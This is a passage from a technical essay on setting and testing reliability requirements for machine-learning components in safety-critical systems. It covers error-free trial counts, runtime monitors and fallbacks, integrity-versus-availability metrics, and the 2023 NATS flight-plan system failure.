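### Why one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials

The most direct evidence for a low error rate is a long run of trials without errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

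(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 error-free trials. A single error raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

The model also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 300,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. With a true error rate of 1 in a million, it would do so 74% of the time.

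The weather company sends 144 forecasts a day, so 300,000 forecasts take 5.7 years. It could save time by running the model on archived weather, but successive forecasts are not independent. If the weather stays much the same for 12 hours, the 72 forecasts from that period may all be right or all be wrong. In the worst case, 300,000 forecasts contain only about 4,200 independent trials and support an error rate of 1 in 1,400. Collecting 300,000 separate 12-hour periods would take 411 years. If the model made no errors on twenty years of archived weather, that would support an error rate of about 1 in 5,000.

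The runway system has the same difficulty. To show that it misses at most 2 signs in 10,000, testers would need to test about 15,000 signs without a miss. The 26,393 images in Pai's calculation would come from only about 2,200 signs if the testers used all 12 images of each. If the system missed none of those signs, the result would only support a claim that it misses at most about 1 sign in 730.

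Real failure records show this kind of clustering. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 times that self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and once the analysis allowed for this, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero, though those at Cruise and Pony AI remained. The data are too old to describe today's cars, but the same correction matters for anyone counting failures in service.

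A change in the inputs also weakens the result. If easterlies go from 5% to 15% of the time, the wind model's error rate roughly doubles, from 0.2% to 0.39%, even though the model is unchanged. For conditions that the test left out, a cautious assessor would again assume that the model is always wrong. The overall rate would then stay below 1 in 100,000 only if such conditions affected no more than one forecast every two years.

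Retraining restarts the count of error-free forecasts, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. If the weather company retrains its model every month, each version produces only 4,320 forecasts in service. Even if all were correct and independent, they would support an error rate of about 1 in 1,400. The company can test each new version on the archive, but it can't add up the error-free months of different versions as if they were one model.

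### Should a learned part have a numerical target?

Aviation engineers assign failure rates to hardware, but for software they specify only how rigorously it must be developed, as with safety integrity levels. According to the main standard for aircraft software, which Lohn quotes, the likelihood of an error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Many engineers would treat learned components the same way, relying on careful development and the architecture around the model.

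Their best argument is that nobody can test the numbers that matter most. The limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure is one in a billion hours, and supporting that figure would take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. A number that nobody can check may also do harm, because it looks like a measurement and other engineers will enter it in their fault trees.

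Supporters of numerical targets can reply that most learned components have easier targets. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, reports that EASA's 2024 concept paper does not allow learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. For a minor failure such as the missing runway alert, a test of 15,000 signs is large but feasible.

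The case for numerical requirements starts with how learned components fail. A programmer who finds an error in ordinary code can usually correct it, so careful work should leave few. A learned model still makes errors after careful work, and the team accepts many of them when it accepts the model. Two teams could follow the same process and produce networks that miss 2% and 20% of images. Designers also need the miss rate to make architectural choices, such as whether to require five or seven detections in 12 images.

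Pai also argues that a fixed model's failures can be treated as random, even though the same input always gives the same output. Inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so wrong outputs do too, and that frequency can go into a fault tree. Pai's tree leaves out errors in ordinary software, as is usual, but includes the learned component's misses. Pai expects regulators to require both a numerical objective and a development assurance level for learned components.

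Supporters of development rigour can answer that such a frequency depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. A hardware failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, but engineers often know how those conditions affect it. They rarely know how a new airport or an unusual winter will change a model's error rate. Only careful work on the data can show which conditions the frequency applies to, so it means little without that work.

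This is a good argument against relying on a number alone, but not against having one. Dalla Corte proposes a compromise based on the "exceedance rate", the share of outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold:

| Worst effect of a wrong output | Limit over all test data | Limit in the most difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10%, less a margin for unseen data | 15% |
| Major | 5%, less the same margin | 7.5% |

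Because difficult conditions have a separate limit, a model can't pass on a good average if it performs badly in fog or at night. If a model fails to meet this limit, the developers must improve it or exclude those conditions from its use. The margin allows for the difference between test results and performance in service, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the real difference exceeds the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with fewer than about 2,000 samples would need a margin of more than 5%, so no model could pass it for a major effect.

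The limit for difficult conditions has no such margin, although those conditions usually have the fewest samples. In one of Dalla Corte's examples, the model exceeds the threshold in about five (4.8%) of the 96 samples taken at night in poor visibility. With so few samples, the true rate could be as high as 11%, above the 7.5% limit.

Pai and Dalla Corte both arrive at 10% for a minor failure, but for different reasons. Pai derives the figure from the safety objective, the 12 images and the rule for confirming a sign. Dalla Corte chooses a figure that is ambitious but achievable, and states that it is not a safety objective in itself, because monitoring, fallbacks and operating limits have to provide the rest of the protection. That is reasonable, but someone still has to show how much protection those measures provide, and they make up most of the safety case if one output in ten may be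 dangerously wrong.

For a safety support case, European law settles part of the dispute. If the weather company promises that at most 4% of its forecasts will be more than ten knots off, it has made a numerical claim and must show that the claim is true. Careful development alone cannot show that. But the company does not have to claim a rate of 1 in 100,000 for anything, and should not if its archive supports only 1 in 5,000. For the most dangerous error, a requirement it could test might be:

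- Over the Alps, with at least 40 stations reporting and easterly winds no more than 10% of the time, reverse the wind direction in fewer than 1 in 4,000 separate 12-hour periods.

About 16 years of archived weather without a reversal would support this figure if easterlies made up about 10% of the test and the model had not trained on those years. If easterlies rise above that share, the figure no longer applies and the company has to test the model again.

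## When withholding doubtful outputs costs availability, 2020 to 2026

Dalla Corte relies on monitors that reject doubtful outputs and fallbacks that take over after a rejection. But monitors also reject some good outputs that users were waiting for. A monitor can therefore raise service integrity while lowering availability, and if a provider sets a requirement for only one of them, meeting it may reduce the other.

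### How a monitor and a fallback work together

The learned part produces an output, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system sends the fallback's output or reports that it has none. In their safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and treat recovery actions separately. The weather company has a rough equivalent of each guard: a program that counts the working stations, a 30-second timer, and a check that compares the wind gauges with the air pressure.

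A monitor needs a minimum detection rate, the share of bad outputs it rejects, and a maximum false alarm rate, the share of good outputs it rejects. Testers need many bad outputs to measure the detection rate. If 1% of outputs are bad, a test with 10,000 outputs contains about 100 bad ones. A monitor that rejects 90 of those 100 could have a true detection rate from about 83% to 94%.

The rejection also has to arrive before anyone acts on the output. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors for a robot that folds cloth, stacks plates and picks up cubes. The robot's control model took 67 milliseconds to run, while the monitors took between 10 and 776. If the robot began a new movement every 67 milliseconds, the slowest monitor would reject a movement after 11 more had begun. The weather company has far more time, with ten minutes between forecasts.

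A monitor is useless if it fails for the same reason as the component it checks, so the two must be independent. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, want engineers to use an FMEA to find common causes of failure and failures that could spread between the two, and then remove them. Engineers can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but must develop the monitor to the safety integrity level that the learned component would have had. This gains little if the monitor is also a learned model, because engineers then have to show that the monitor meets that level, which they could not show for the original component.

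They also propose an approach that relies less on withholding outputs, using three or more learned components that differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. Suppose the weather company ran three models, each wrong on 1% of forecasts, and sent the middle of their three wind speeds. If the models' errors were independent, at most about 30 forecasts in 100,000 would be wrong. If a tenth of each model's errors were mistakes that all three made, at least 100 would be wrong.

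The fallback needs its own limits on how often it may be wrong, how quickly it must take over, how much of the load it must carry and for how long. The weather company's last valid forecast can serve for 30 minutes, which covers up to three missing forecasts. If the monitor rejects eight forecasts in a row during a storm, users get nothing in place of the last five, whereas they would always have a wind figure if the eight rejections were scattered over a day.

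### When rejecting outputs adds errors

Suppose a learned component makes 100,000 predictions, of which 1,000 are bad. Its monitor catches 900 of the bad ones (90%) and wrongly rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones (5%). It therefore withholds 5,850 predictions and lets 100 bad ones through. The share of bad predictions among those delivered falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but without a fallback, nearly 6% of requests go unanswered.

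With a fallback that is wrong on 10% of the withheld cases, every request gets an answer. The fallback adds 585 errors to the 100 that the monitor missed, so 685 remain, compared with 1,000 without a monitor. The improvement disappears if the fallback is wrong on more than about 15.4% of the withheld cases, because 15.4% of 5,850 is 900, the number of bad predictions the monitor caught. The break-even point is:

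break-even error rate = *db* / (*db* + *a*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of predictions that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false alarm rate. As the model improves, the fallback must be more accurate to reduce errors overall. If retraining reduces the bad predictions from 1,000 to 100 and the monitor's rates stay the same, the fallback's break-even error rate falls to about 1.8%. The same monitor and fallback would then increase errors from 100 to about 520, so engineers need to repeat this calculation after every retraining.

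Engineers also have to measure the fallback's error rate on the withheld cases. Suppose the fallback is wrong in 5% of the cases where the monitor rejects a correct prediction, but in 60% of the cases where it rejects an incorrect one, because whatever caused the model's error also affects the fallback. The total is then about 890 errors. An engineer who relied on a 5% error rate measured on ordinary cases would have expected about 390.

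Many monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which to reject an output. The table compares three invented settings, again with a fallback that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Setting | Bad predictions rejected | Good predictions rejected | Withheld | Bad predictions let through | Fallback errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 1,690 | 300 | 169 | 469 |
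| Middle | 90% | 5% | 5,850 | 100 | 585 | 685 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 20,790 | 10 | 2,079 | 2,089 |

The strict setting has the best detection rate but produces more than twice as many errors as the component would with no monitor. The lenient setting produces the fewest errors, but it lets through three times as many undetected bad predictions as the middle setting. If the system marks fallback outputs, users can treat those with caution. Moving from the lenient to the middle setting then removes 200 unmarked errors and adds 416 marked ones, which is worthwhile if an unmarked error does more than about twice as much harm as a marked one. The weather company would have to ask its users whether it does.

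### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics for judging a monitor by its effect on the system around it. They give each prediction a safety return, which measures how safe the events that follow it are, and a mission return, which measures how far the system gets with its task. They then take averages over all the inputs the system may meet:

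- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety return with a perfect model minus the safety return with the real model and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, each bad prediction that the monitor accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and each good prediction that it rejects counts as one unit of lost availability. The monitor in the worked example then has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0495. This scoring assumes a perfect fallback, because it counts every rejection of a bad prediction as a complete success. If the fallback's 585 errors are also counted, the safety gain falls to about 0.003.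 The safety gain becomes negative if the fallback is wrong more than 15.4% of the time.

Guerin and colleagues tested monitors in several applications and scored each one in two ways. The results for two of them were:

| Application | What the scoring counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergency braking | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
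| | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone emergency landing | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not relevant |
| | Safety of the zone chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not relevant |

In the braking simulation, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The researchers ran it 53 times with smoke, sun flare and other disturbances in the camera images. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and looked for implausible changes between images, such as a detection that suddenly appeared in front of the car. It caught about three quarters of the errors in individual images and rejected few good images. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of them and reduced availability by 80%.

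Availability was poor because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 images, so even with a false alarm rate of 1% per image, 89% of runs would have at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less availability.

The drone uses its landing system after losing track of its position. A model proposes safe landing zones from a camera image, and the monitor checks each one again at a higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers counted unsafe zones, but only about a third when they considered only the zone the drone would choose. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse option, so false alarms reduce safety as well as availability.

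Later researchers have taken up this approach. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends evaluating a monitor within its system, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three metrics to a monitor for driving and warns that unnecessary interventions make perception less available.

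### Do monitors detect errors or unfamiliar inputs?

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, on the assumption that models fail on them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Guerin's group, which found that such differences predict failure only roughly at best. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one.

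One study compared three kinds of monitor for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a fairly strict standard, which requires the predicted box to overlap closely with the runway. The percentages below are calculated from this error rate and the published safety gains and availability costs.

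| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong detections rejected | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified approach | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether brightness, saturation and two other image properties are in the usual range for the training images | 20% | 19% |
| Model errors | Whether values inside the model resemble those from correct detections | 20% | 8% |
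| All three | | 48% | 39% |

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs was barely better than rejecting images at random. The monitor that checked the model's internal state was more selective, but it missed four errors in five. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images, but the share of wrong detections among the accepted images fell only from 20% to 18%. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

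The result is a little unfair to the first monitor, because a system should reject an image from outside its specified conditions even if the model gets it right. The monitors were also simple ones chosen to illustrate each category, so other designs may do better.

A second test used deliberately damaged images. In heavy artificial fog, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 96% of the errors but also 94% of the correct detections, because it was detecting the fog rather than the errors. With a moderate frosted blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 16% of the errors and 22% of the correct detections. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for abnormal images because these are rare in practice. That would be less acceptable at an airport with frequent fog, where pilots would lose the function in the weather when they most need it.

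Errors are more closely linked to unfamiliar inputs in some applications. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) examines a model used in managing computer hardware. The model failed on inputs whose eight measurements were all distributed differently from the training data, although no single measurement was enough to detect a failure.

Results on one task may also be a poor guide to results on another. The robot tests in *ReAP* measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor called FIPER scored 0.80 when the robot picked up cubes but 0.51 when it folded cloth. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that a monitor's results hold only for the model and application tested.

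A requirement for the weather company's monitor should therefore refer to the installed model's errors, for example "Reject at least 90% of forecasts that are more than 15 knots off, and at most 5% of the others." If the requirement were instead "Detect unusual weather", the monitor could reject every forecast in a storm, including the good ones.

### The British flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

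A British flight-plan system, which had no learned component, failed by withholding all its output in response to one doubtful input. An independent panel investigated the failure for the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

NATS (En Route), the main provider of air traffic services in the UK, used the system to find the part of each flight that crosses UK airspace and pass the details to controllers. At 08:32 the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. When it searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error, and the system disconnected itself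 to keep apparently corrupt data from controllers.

The backup system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It would have helped if a computer had broken down, but an input that the software couldn't handle would stop both systems, as happened with the two units on Ariane 5.

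The remaining fallback was to enter flight data by hand. Staff could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers also had stored data for the next four hours, but after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes to it. Flight restrictions began at 11:00, and by 13:00 the limit was 30 flights an hour for the whole of UK airspace. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure.

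The panel found no reports of safety occurrences caused directly by the failure, so the system protected integrity. The loss of availability affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

The fallback could support normal traffic for about two hours, but the repair took six. More staff could have narrowed this gap. NATS estimated that about 200 additional people could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity in the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of this extra staffing. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel accepted that staffing on this scale was not justified.

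A faster repair looks more promising. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, whose engineers found the solution, until more than four hours after the failure. Automatic processing resumed about 1 hour 50 minutes after that call. If NATS had called within the first hour and the repair had taken just as long, the system would have been running again by about 11:20, soon after the restrictions began.

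The panel also thought that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The manufacturer pointed out that later messages can amend earlier ones, so the system must not lose any. These are good reasons not to delete a plan, but they do not rule out a limited quarantine. A possible requirement is:

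- If the system cannot process a plan, hold it and all later messages about that flight for manual handling, and continue with other flights. Stop automatic processing if this happens to more than five flights in ten minutes.

The original 2018 software had a check that would have sent the plan for manual handling while the rest continued. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known the check existed. A written requirement with its own test would probably have revealed the loss. Retraining can remove useful behaviour from a learned component in the same way.

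NATS and the manufacturer both argued that testing before operation could not reasonably have found such a rare case, since the system had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans. By the usual calculation for trials without a failure, that record supports a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 5 million. The system had processed about 3 million plans a year since 2018, so the record could not rule out a failure of this kind every 20 months.

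### Writing the two requirements as a pair

As with the "no answer" code, a limit on wrong outputs needs a matching limit on missing ones. Both limits must apply to the same test, with the same model, monitor threshold and fallback. Otherwise a team could pass the integrity test with a strict threshold and the availability test with a lenient one.

For the component in the worked example, the paired requirement could be:

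- In one test of 100,000 representative requests, with the settings that will be used in operation, meet all of the following limits.
- Integrity: let through at most 120 bad predictions, and deliver at most 750 wrong outputs in total, including those from the fallback.
- Availability: answer at least 93% of requests with a prediction from the learned part, and at least 99.9% with either a prediction or a marked fallback output, within one second.

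The example passes. It lets through 100 bad predictions, makes 685 errors in total, and answers 94.15% of requests with the learned part. A monitor that rejected nothing would let through 1,000 bad predictions, and rejecting 6% of predictions at random would reduce that to about 940. Rejecting every prediction would fail the 93% limit. A fallback that always returned a useless number would meet the availability limits but add 5,850 errors.

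Like an overall accuracy figure, these limits can hide a failure in one condition. If strong easterly winds blow 5% of the time, the weather company's monitor could reject every forecast in those winds and still accept more than 93% overall. Each important condition therefore needs its own pair of limits. In strong easterlies, for example, the monitor might have to accept at least 80% of forecasts and let through no more than a stated number of bad ones.

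The length of each interruption needs a limit too, because 99.9% availability over a year allows a single outage of almost nine hours. The fallback should carry the full load for longer than the longest repair the provider expects. If it can't, as in the British case, the service specification should state how much it can carry and for how long. The specification should also state how often users will receive fallback outputs and how accurate those outputs are, so that users can judge whether the degraded service is acceptable.

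If no threshold meets both limits, the developers need a better model, monitor or fallback, or a narrower range of operating conditions. They may also ask users to accept a weaker limit, but they should not relax a limit just because it is easier to change. After the system enters service, an operator tired of false alarms may want to raise the threshold for rejecting outputs. This would improve availability at once, but the additional errors might go unnoticed for months. The provider should therefore treat a new threshold as a change to the functional system and repeat the whole test before using it.
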